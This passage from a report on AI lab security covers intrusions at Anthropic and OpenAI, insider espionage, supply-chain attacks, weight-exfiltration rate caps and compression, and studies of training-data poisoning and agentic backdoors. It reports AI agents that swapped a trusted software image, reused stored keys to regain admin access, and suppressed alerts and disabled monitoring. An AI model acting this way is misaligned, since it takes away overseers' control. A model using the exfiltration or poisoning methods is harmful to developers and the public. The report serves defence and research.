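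Anthropic confirmed the entry but disputes how serious it was. It said the agents saw limited information from its IT, sales and human resources systems, but did not reach model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

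Both companies have a reason to favor their own version of events, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has to reassure customers. But they agree that outsiders got in and that Anthropic itself detected at least part of the activity. Nothing public suggests the weights were close to being exposed. The chat messages are more worrying than the salaries because they may contain algorithmic insights. It is not publicly known how much technical discussion the agents could read.

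### Insiders at OpenAI and Google

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded it had been there for about two days. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with planting it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that officials described an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology.

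*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint, which rests partly on camera footage that places the engineer near the room on several dates. The complaint also alleges that he used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and executives' locations, and that security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag. He has pleaded not guilty.

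OpenAI found that the recorder's contents were encrypted, and what it captured is not public. The company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Prosecutors cited the engineer's resources and ties to Saudi Arabia in asking a judge to keep him in custody, Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reported. Those ties are relevant to whether he might flee, but they do not show that he was working for a government.

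In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, who had worked at Google as a software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding joined Google in May 2019 and began taking confidential files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the chips, machines and software platform that Google's data centres use to train large models. Prosecutors said that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia.

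In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, because he found the evidence insufficient (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft convictions, and Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

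The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The engineer still took thousands of pages from Google, one of the world's best-resourced technology companies. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, almost two years after the thefts began.

### Attacks through shared software

AI developers rely on large amounts of software that other people maintain, so an attacker can reach many of them by corrupting one package. In December 2022, an attacker targeted PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training AI models, by publishing a malicious package with the same name as one of PyTorch's components. For about five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux could receive the malicious package, which copied login keys and other files from their machines. The attack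 did not affect the stable version.

In 2026, someone used a similar deception on Hugging Face, uploading a fake OpenAI repository that rose to the top of the site's trending list. When a user ran it, it downloaded and installed a program that steals passwords and other data. Because the harmful part was stored elsewhere, a scan of the repository's files would not have found it. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026), from a little-known security site, puts the number of users at 244,000, though that may count downloads rather than infected machines. Hugging Face removed the repository after the security company HiddenLayer reported it.

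The agents in OpenAI's July tests tried the same kind of attack. Starting on 9 July, they replaced a trusted software image on the package server with one they controlled and kept the original name. Any machine that requested the image would have received and run their version. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked, but found no evidence that any other job used the altered image.

### Physical attacks

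Military strikes have already put data centres out of action. In early March 2026, days after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Amazon's cloud customers in the region had outages. Cloud companies spread their services over several buildings so that the services keep running if one building is lost, but this can fail when an attacker hits two at once.

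These were general cloud sites, not known to be centres of frontier training. A training cluster would be harder to replace, because the operator can't resume training from a saved checkpoint until it finds another cluster.

Attackers have also targeted people who work in AI. On 10 April 2026, a man from Texas threw a firebomb at a San Francisco home and tried to set fire to the office of a related business, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The complaint alleges that he had travelled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive of a major AI company. The case involved no data centre.

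### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That still appears to hold a year later. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach its weights, OpenAI saw no sign that its weights were accessed in the recorder case, and Ding took documents and designs. OpenAI lists credentials and administrator access, but no weights, among the things its agents reached on its research cluster.

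In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA language models, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. The leak breached Meta's terms but did not involve a break-in.

A leak of that kind is obvious because the person responsible publishes the result. No similar case involving a closed frontier model is known, which is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen one and posted it. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one for its own use, because a state would try to leave no trace and the developer might not notice the theft.

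The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how much a developer can miss. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only a week after the attack ended, even though the agents were noisy, made no serious effort to hide from human investigators and worked on machines that the company ran. Boone reported that OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A skilled intruder who made their activity look like ordinary traffic would be harder to find.

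A developer that detects a theft may decide not to announce it. Disclosure can frighten customers and investors, lead to lawsuits and show other attackers what worked. Few laws require a report, and most of those are new. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. Executives told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They had concluded that the hacker took no customer data and had no link to a foreign government.

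Even voluntary openness depends on how people treat the companies that practise it. METR's researchers wrote that they knew while drafting and editing their report that it might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, but they stood by their conclusions. The public therefore mostly hears about cases in which an outsider was harmed, a prosecutor brought charges or the intruder wanted publicity, and is least likely to hear about quiet thefts from a developer's own network.

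## How can model weights be kept from leaving the data centre?

Because model weights are very large files, developers can slow a theft by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold them. Hardware on the outgoing cable enforces the limit, so an intruder who controls every server behind it still cannot send data any faster. If copying takes long enough, the model will be out of date before the intruder has all of it, even if nobody detects the theft.

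An upload limit works only if a model's useful output is small compared with its weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay from February 2024, considered a hypothetical future model whose weights fill 100 terabytes. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the eight billion people on Earth, the books, compressed to one bit per token, would also fill 100 terabytes. The essay gave a limit about a 25% chance of cheaply stopping every theft that didn't involve getting past the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

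### The arithmetic of a cap

A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief would need about 11.6 days to copy it through a cable limited to one megabyte a second, but only about 17 hours if they first compressed the weights sixteenfold. The developer would have to lower the limit by the same factor, to 62.5 kilobytes a second, to make the copying take 11.6 days again.

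A lower cap also means the service can support fewer users. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that the average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. The table applies that figure to three caps on the one-terabyte model. If the weights were compressed a hundredfold, the lowest cap would restore the time needed to steal them to 11.6 days.

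| Cap per second | Time to copy 1 TB | Compressed 16× | Compressed 100× | Text users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.9 million |
| 62.5 kB | 185 days | 11.6 days | 1.9 days | 180,000 |
| 10 kB | 3.2 years | 72 days | 11.6 days | 29,000 |

The copying times are minimums, because they assume a thief uses the whole cap, which would leave nothing for users and be noticed. The user numbers are too high, because they assume demand is spread evenly over the day, while a real service has to handle peaks. Even 11.6 days is a modest margin. Making the copying take six months, even with sixteenfold compression, would require a cap of about 4 kilobytes a second, enough for some 11,000 people.

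The developer also has to be sure that the cap works. Redwood Research suggested several independent monitors on the outgoing cable, some built from different hardware in case one supplier's parts contain a backdoor. The cable should be physically unable to carry data much faster than the limit.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that the company was using in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls. Anthropic expected to reach limits low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult, which implies it had not yet done so. In the meantime, its systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. The company aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It also found that setting limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond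 to intrusions.

### Fitting a service through a narrow exit

A developer can serve more people under the same cap by sending less data for each answer. Redwood Research proposed splitting the service between an inner data centre, which holds the weights, and an outer one, which deals with users. The outer centre already has the user's prompt, so the inner one doesn't need to send it back. The model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts can usually stay in the inner centre.

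Answers compress well if both centres run the same small model, one that the developer could accept losing. The small model predicts each token of the answer. If it gave the correct token a probability of one half, the inner centre needs to send only one bit, and a near-certain token takes almost none. The outer centre makes the same predictions and uses the bits to reconstruct the text. The predictions have to match exactly, and small numerical differences between machines can garble the result.

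*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this saves. On real chatbot conversations, a small model adapted to the topic compressed the text to about a tenth of the space its tokens would normally take, with nothing lost. At that rate, the 62.5-kilobyte cap would serve about 3.9 million people instead of 180,000. The gain is more than tenfold because tokens are already more compact than plain letters. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible lowered the ratio to between 0.03 and 0.04 on mathematics problems and hardly changed accuracy.

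They also tested a method that lets only ten bits leave the inner centre for each answer. A small model outside drafts the answer and sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it. Of the problems that the small model had failed and a larger model had solved, the small model then solved 23 to 72% on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones.

Much of that improvement came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of algebra problems, it did about as well answering its own questions as it did when the large model answered them. The large model also had the correct answers when it replied, which it would not have for a real user's problem. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using the method in a layered service, with the tightest caps on the strongest models, but they tested it only on questions with checkable answers.

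### How small a thief can make the weights

Thieves can also compress a model, and more aggressively than its developer would. A developer needs the compressed model to run quickly, which has limited the reduction to about fourfold. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with further training.

Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open-weight models. They compressed one with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, but it is closer to fourteenfold. They then trained the compressed model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount its developer had used. The model scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before compression and 54.9% after this training. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the ability must have survived in the compressed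 weights.

A model with 7 billion parameters lost far more, with its score dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed roughly tenfold, to 1.52 bits per parameter. The researchers used only 50 million tokens of training to repair it, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so a thief who trained it for longer might recover more of the score.

The paper's claim that compression could exceed a hundredfold has weaker support. It rests on a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals at 0.1 bits per parameter, but the researchers did not fully evaluate what that model could still do. Even the better-supported results come from small models and a general knowledge test, so they provide little evidence about whether a compressed frontier model could still carry out a long cyberattack, the kind of ability that would make it worth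 stealing.

How far weights can be compressed also depends on their original format. Developers often run models at 8 bits per parameter or fewer, and going from 8 bits to 1.15 is only sevenfold compression. At a megabyte a second, the one-terabyte model would then take 40 hours to copy, rather than the 17 hours it would take with sixteenfold compression. Sixteenfold compression from 8 bits leaves half a bit per parameter. The smaller model's score fell to 48.4% at about that level, so present evidence suggests that a cap designed for sixteenfold compression has some margin.

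### How long a hidden theft would take

Brown and colleagues also estimated the chance that a theft would succeed. Their attacker already controls a server that answers users' requests and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot enter the building. The developer allows only as much outbound traffic as its users need and inspects all of it. The attacker therefore has to disguise the weights as ordinary output and send them to accounts under its control. The time in days is

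T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of their output that can carry stolen data. If the developer has a fixed chance p of detecting the attack each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

For a model of roughly GPT-4's size, the researchers assumed 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. They also assumed that the attacker controlled 200,000 accounts and could use a tenth of the output sent to them. With these numbers, the formula gives the following times.

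| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32× |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding images, voice or video to a service can reduce the time needed to steal the weights even more than compression does. The paper suggests keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce pictures and sound, with a low limit on the data sent between them, so that little more than text leaves the servers that hold the model's weights.

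The study assumes a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, compression raises the chance of success for the text service from about 0.25% to 83%. At 1% per day, the compressed theft would succeed only about 15% of the time. Nobody has measured the true detection rate, and the study does not account for the likelihood that a busier attacker is easier to notice.

A developer can also reduce the share of outgoing traffic that an attacker can use to smuggle out weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether each answer really came from the model running normally. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the usable share to under 0.5%. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. Compressing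 the weights sixteenfold would shorten this to about 12.5 days, so the check works best together with a low cap on outgoing data. The check also sets off an alarm if the thief moves quickly, though the alarm may come too late if the weights leave within minutes. A thief who moves slowly enough to avoid detection may end up with a model that is no longer worth having.

Changing the weights themselves has so far helped less. Brown and colleagues tested three ways of doing so:

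- They trained a model so that its weights were harder to compress. This raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10%.
- They looked at altering the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. They then found a way for an attacker to undo the changes, and concluded that the method was not enough on its own.
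- They hid a watermark in the weights that recorded when and where a copy had been in use. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training.

A watermark could help a developer prove that a model was stolen and identify the site it came from, but it doesn't prevent theft. The researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove it. They also tested it on only 1.2 million tokens of further training, far fewer than a thief would need to repair heavily compressed weights, so the watermark might not survive the kind of theft they describe.

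### Weight enclaves and training across several sites

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies the cap to a weight enclave, the isolated part of a network that contains the only machines able to read the protected weights. Training, fine-tuning, answering requests and research on the model's internal workings all happen inside it. Anything that doesn't need direct access to the weights stays outside, which keeps the number of machines and programs behind the cap small.

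The wider network around the enclave has no connection to the internet, so this design suits a model that a company uses internally, for instance to automate its own research. Employees' requests have to fit under the cap too. The standard suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers and sending out summaries of results instead of raw data. It also suggests that the protected model send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out. The draft does not yet give a figure for the cap. It calls for other controls if the outputs are not much smaller than the weights.

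Developers sometimes have to move an entire model, for example from the site that trained it to another enclave. The standard bans direct network links between enclaves and requires any transfer too large for the cap to go on encrypted physical media. A fast link would give an intruder a permanent way around the cap. A courier can deliver a terabyte on an encrypted drive within a day, people can approve and record each trip, and a thief can't read the drive without the key.

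These rules conflict with training one model at several sites. The sites would have to exchange gradients repeatedly, and a full set of gradients is about as large as the weights because it has one number for every parameter. Any link fast enough to keep two sites synchronised could also carry the weights out quickly. At one megabyte a second, a single exchange for the one-terabyte model would take 11.6 days, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

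The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that training across several sites may be infeasible under its rules. It offers one speculative alternative, in which sites doing reinforcement learning synchronise once a day by physical delivery. The standard also leaves open whether several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance link against attack by a state. If they could, the ban might be relaxed. Otherwise, a developer that wants this level of protection may have to fit its training into one building or find a method that exchanges far less data.

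### Scrambling the memory of rented accelerators

Capping the amount of data that can leave a data centre doesn't stop someone inside it from reading the weights. This is a particular problem for developers that rent accelerators, because another company owns the hardware and other customers may share it. An attacker might read an accelerator's memory from a neighbouring machine, or attach a device to the connection between the accelerator and the server's main processor.

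The stolen bytes are easy to interpret because serving software normally puts a model's weights in long, continuous blocks and loads them in a predictable order. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) presents software that loads the model's layers in random order, scatters their contents around the accelerator's memory, and can reshuffle them while the model is running. The software also fills the connection's spare capacity with meaningless traffic, so a thief has less capacity for copying the weights out.

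In tests without this protection, the researchers rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model from a copy of the memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. With the extra traffic, copying 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes, up from about 45 seconds.

Users' requests did not take measurably longer in normal operation. Loading took an extra 9.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion, the largest tested. Each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator, which had little effect on performance when reshuffles were at least a thousand processing steps apart.

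CloakLM doesn't encrypt the weights, and Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". A better method of reassembling the pieces might defeat it. The researchers simulated the attack on the connection, because the real one requires special hardware, and they tried it on a small classifier instead of a language model. CloakLM protects models in service but not training runs, and it assumes that the attacker does not control the server, which stores the map of the scrambled memory. It would therefore not stop the attacker in the compression study, who has already taken over the server. Developers could combine it with confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a running program.

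### What a cap leaves exposed

Redwood Research warned that hackers who can't remove a model's weights could still run the model inside the data centre without the usual monitoring, though it considered this less harmful than losing the weights. A cap on outgoing data also doesn't prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers that the service is meant to send out.

Limiting how much data can leave over the network does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Redwood Research proposed a building with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch each other. These measures are expensive, but a thief who has to enter the building takes a much greater personal risk than one who works from abroad.

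A cap protects small models much less because there is less data to copy. A model with 8 billion parameters at one byte each could be copied out under the 62.5-kilobyte-a-second cap in about 36 hours, or a little over two hours if compressed sixteenfold. Making the compressed theft last 11.6 days would require a cap of 500 bytes a second, enough for about 1,400 users of uncompressed text. Developers often build small models to serve large numbers of people cheaply, so the models that most need a low cap also generate the most traffic.

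Algorithmic insights are even smaller. A ten-page description of a training method takes up about 30 kilobytes, so it could leave in three seconds even under the cap of 10 kilobytes per second. Much of the research that produces such documents also takes place outside the weight enclave, where the cap does not apply.

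## How can training runs and control systems be protected from tampering?

Tampering, unlike theft, leaves a developer with a model it can no longer trust. A cap on outgoing data doesn't help against tampering, because the attacker is sending data in, and a few kilobytes in the right file may be enough.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes attacks that degrade a model from attacks that subvert it. Degradation makes a model slower or less capable, which ordinary performance tests should reveal. Subversion makes it serve the attacker, for example through a general political bias, which its developer could expose by asking enough questions on political topics. A backdoor is harder to find because the unwanted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about models that would scheme for an attacker without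 needing a trigger. In June 2026 they judged that models could not yet do this but might soon.

They consider states the most likely attackers, but a lone researcher has already carried out a simple version of such an attack. In 2025, someone known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

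### Where tampering can enter

An attacker can interfere at any stage between the raw data and the answer a user reads. Each stage needs its own check, because a later check may not catch tampering that an earlier one missed.

| Entry point | What an attacker could do | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant documents that teach a hidden behaviour | Quarantine, filters and a record of each item's source |
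| Code | Change the training program or the data filters | Run only reviewed, signed code |
| Checkpoints | Replace the saved weights before a restart | Compare the file's hash with a signed record |
| Documents that shape the model's values | Reword a principle or add an example | Keep every version and require two approvals for changes |
| Released model | Swap in a different model | Verify the hash before release and again on the servers |
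| The model's instructions | Insert a backdoor's trigger | Sign the instructions together with the model |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. To sign a file, its owner combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it.

Hashes work well for detecting a swapped model, which might otherwise go unnoticed because it performs normally. Cruder changes to the weights are easier to see. Banerjee and Aarne point out that random noise makes the loss jump and that zeroed weights are obvious on inspection.

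Some developers train their models on documents that set out how the model should behave. These are short enough to read in full, and a version history shows who changed what. The much larger sets of examples that developers use after the main training run are harder to check. Outsiders rarely have access to them, but an insider can study the filters and write poisoned examples that pass them. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even though researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

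### How much poisoned data is enough?

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

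With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

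During fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

However, writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study did not test whether backdoors from the main training run survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. The researchers found some evidence that they might fade. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

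A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

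One trigger was ordinary text that might already be on the target's machine, such as part of a file path. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
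|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command and did about as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks, so a developer who tested only normal behaviour would have had no warning. Poison that stated the rule in plain prose worked far better than poison that imitated a conversation with an AI, with success rates of 92.7% and 3.2% for the largest model and the ordinary trigger. The more effective poison is also harder to filter, because plain prose looks like the rest of the web.

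These results required far more than 250 poisoned documents, since a 0.1% poisoning rate meant about 500,000. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Neither study shows that a few hundred documents can put a reliable backdoor in a finished agent.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of doing this through public comments. Comments appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a public web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages carrying those comments then passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that a randomly chosen page would carry a planted comment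 into the training data.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which automated posting could manage. Planting 500,000 would take nearly 400 million pages, which would be much harder to hide. The estimate relies on one openly documented set of filters, and Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites. An attacker who owned popular websites or had an accomplice inside the developer might have a much better chance of success.

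Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. When this poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, it raised the preference for that company by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. After instruction tuning on clean data, the effect fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

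Larger models therefore kept less of a planted opinion but, in the agent experiments, more of a planted backdoor. This may be because clean training covers ordinary questions, which overwrites a general preference, but rarely includes the trigger needed to overwrite a backdoor. Neither team tested this explanation.

Attackers who only want to make a model worse face different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raised perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed

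Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The damage therefore depends on the share of poison, and a small number of documents in a huge dataset should do little.

If training responded smoothly to poison, the exponent a would normally be 2, so halving the share of poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in the data. Discounting extreme examples limits the poison's influence but loses some of that information. In their theory, the best compromise gives a = 2β/(β + γ), where β describes how quickly the loss of useful information shrinks as extreme examples get more weight, and γ describes how quickly the poison's influence grows. This makes a less than 2, so small amounts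 of poison do more harm than a smooth theory would predict.

All these experiments used models much smaller than frontier models. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but confirming this would take a far larger training budget. Frontier developers may add a stage of training on carefully chosen data between the main run and the final tuning, and its effect on poison is unknown. The backdoors in these studies produced simple, fixed behaviours, and it might be much harder to teach a coding agent to insert a different, subtle flaw into each program it edits. The evidence is strong enough that developers cannot rely on the size of a dataset to dilute poison, but it does not show how many poisoned documents would subvert a frontier model.

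### Quarantine for outside data

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires developers to hold all outside data in a staging area that is physically separate from their internal systems. Automated detectors screen the data there, and people review what the detectors flag or can't process, or a sample of it if there is too much. The rule covers test questions, code and configuration files as well as training text. Developers also record which version of a detector screened each dataset, so they can rescan it when detectors improve.

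According to the standard, today's best detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, would be enough to backdoor it. If a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would need to plant 287 million tokens, still only 0.00029% of the data. If it caught 99%, the attacker would need 29 million. The hypothetical model has almost 400 times as many parameters as the largest model Souly and colleagues tested, so the 250-document assumption may be wrong. Stricter filters also remove good text, which can make the model worse.

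Developers can reduce their exposure to poisoned data before filtering. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from web pages, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find additions. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training. In tests, rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived.

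Attackers can also target the filters. Someone who knows how the filters work can write poisoned data that passes them, and someone who can edit them can make them accept it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing the work among teams so that few people know the whole system. They also recommend occasionally planting known bad samples, since a filter that misses them may have been altered. Once data has passed, developers can keep it in write-once storage, with copies at several sites, and regularly recalculate its hashes to check for changes.

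### Weaknesses in the management layer

None of these checks is reliable if the attacker controls the machines that perform them. Administrators manage servers remotely through baseboard management controllers. According to Guo and Tomlinson, known flaws in these controllers can leak passwords, give an outsider full remote access, or let an intruder move from the controller into the server. Administrators normally reach the controllers over a separate management network, which protects them only if ordinary servers and researchers' laptops can't connect to it.

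An intruder who compromises a management controller can also change the server's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine and runs its components. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. In clouds that rent out whole machines, a customer with full control of a server may be able to leave malicious firmware behind for the next customer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would require accelerators to reject any firmware that the manufacturer had not signed, even when an attacker fully controls the server around them. This relies on a hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks software before it runs.

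Attackers can also exploit orchestration software, such as Kubernetes, which runs jobs in containers. Containers isolate programs that share a machine, but a program that breaks out of its container may be able to read other programs' memory or take over the host. Flaws in the orchestration software's interfaces could let an intruder intercept training data or alter weights.

Accelerators can also leak data between jobs. If the operator does not clear an accelerator's memory after one customer's job, the next customer may be able to read what remains. Researchers have shown that Rowhammer, a technique in which a program changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby ones, works on GPUs and can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. A developer can avoid both problems for its most important runs by not sharing the hardware.

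### Signed code, records and two approvals

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows machines inside a weight enclave to run only software that has passed testing and carries a valid signature. It bans interactive coding there because code that runs as soon as someone types it gets no review. Researchers and AI agents can still try out unreviewed programs outside the enclave, in confined environments with few permissions. Even with signatures, a compromised server might combine several approved operations to do something nobody approved, so the standard suggests that firmware also check the order in which operations run.

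Provenance records list the data, code, settings and earlier checkpoint used to produce each checkpoint. Ideally, a developer would record enough about every training step for an auditor to repeat it, but saving just the weights of a one-terabyte model at each of 100,000 steps would take 100 petabytes. Repeating a step may also give slightly different numbers, even when nobody has interfered. Developers can therefore verify saved checkpoints much more easily than the training between them.

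Two-person approval prevents one dishonest employee, or an attacker with one stolen account, from completing a dangerous action. The standard requires it for privileged commands, and for operations on protected weights at least one of the two people must have the highest level of vetting. Cryptography can enforce the rule by splitting a key so that neither person can act alone. The rule also has to apply to executives, who Banerjee and Aarne warn may be able to override such controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

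Least privilege means giving each person, program and AI agent only the permissions that its current task requires. An agent that helps train a model should not be able to change the tests, approve the release or read the signing keys. This would make it harder for a misaligned model to tamper with its successor. Access to stored keys needs to be limited too, since OpenAI's agents used keys left in readable storage to regain administrator access in July 2026.

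### One checkpoint on its way to release

Here is how a developer with these defences in place might release a checkpoint that has just finished reinforcement learning.

1. The training system saves the checkpoint, calculates its hash and signs it with a key that researchers can't read. It adds a provenance record.
2. A separate system tests that exact file and signs the results. It examines the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, because behavioural tests alone are unlikely to find a backdoor.
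3. A researcher or an AI agent proposes the release and includes the hash of the instructions that the model will receive in service. The proposer can't approve the request.
4. Two authorised people separately check the file's history, test results and instructions. Each approves with a personal key.
5. The release system verifies both approvals and copies the file to the servers. It refuses any file with a different hash, even if an administrator asks.
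6. The servers check the weights and instructions again at regular intervals. If a hash doesn't match, the system takes that server out of service and reloads the approved version.

If an intruder replaced the checkpoint after testing, its hash would no longer match and the release would stop at step 5. But the checks only prove that the file is the one the developer trained and tested. Every hash and signature would still be valid if a poisoned document had entered the training data months earlier.

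For this reason, Hu and colleagues recommend also checking what a finished agent does. The operator can run it in a sandbox, block commands that aren't on an approved list, and ask a person to confirm risky actions. The agent in their experiment had to issue a visible command to do any harm, so a monitor could have blocked that command without knowing the trigger.

### Hardware faults, power and cooling

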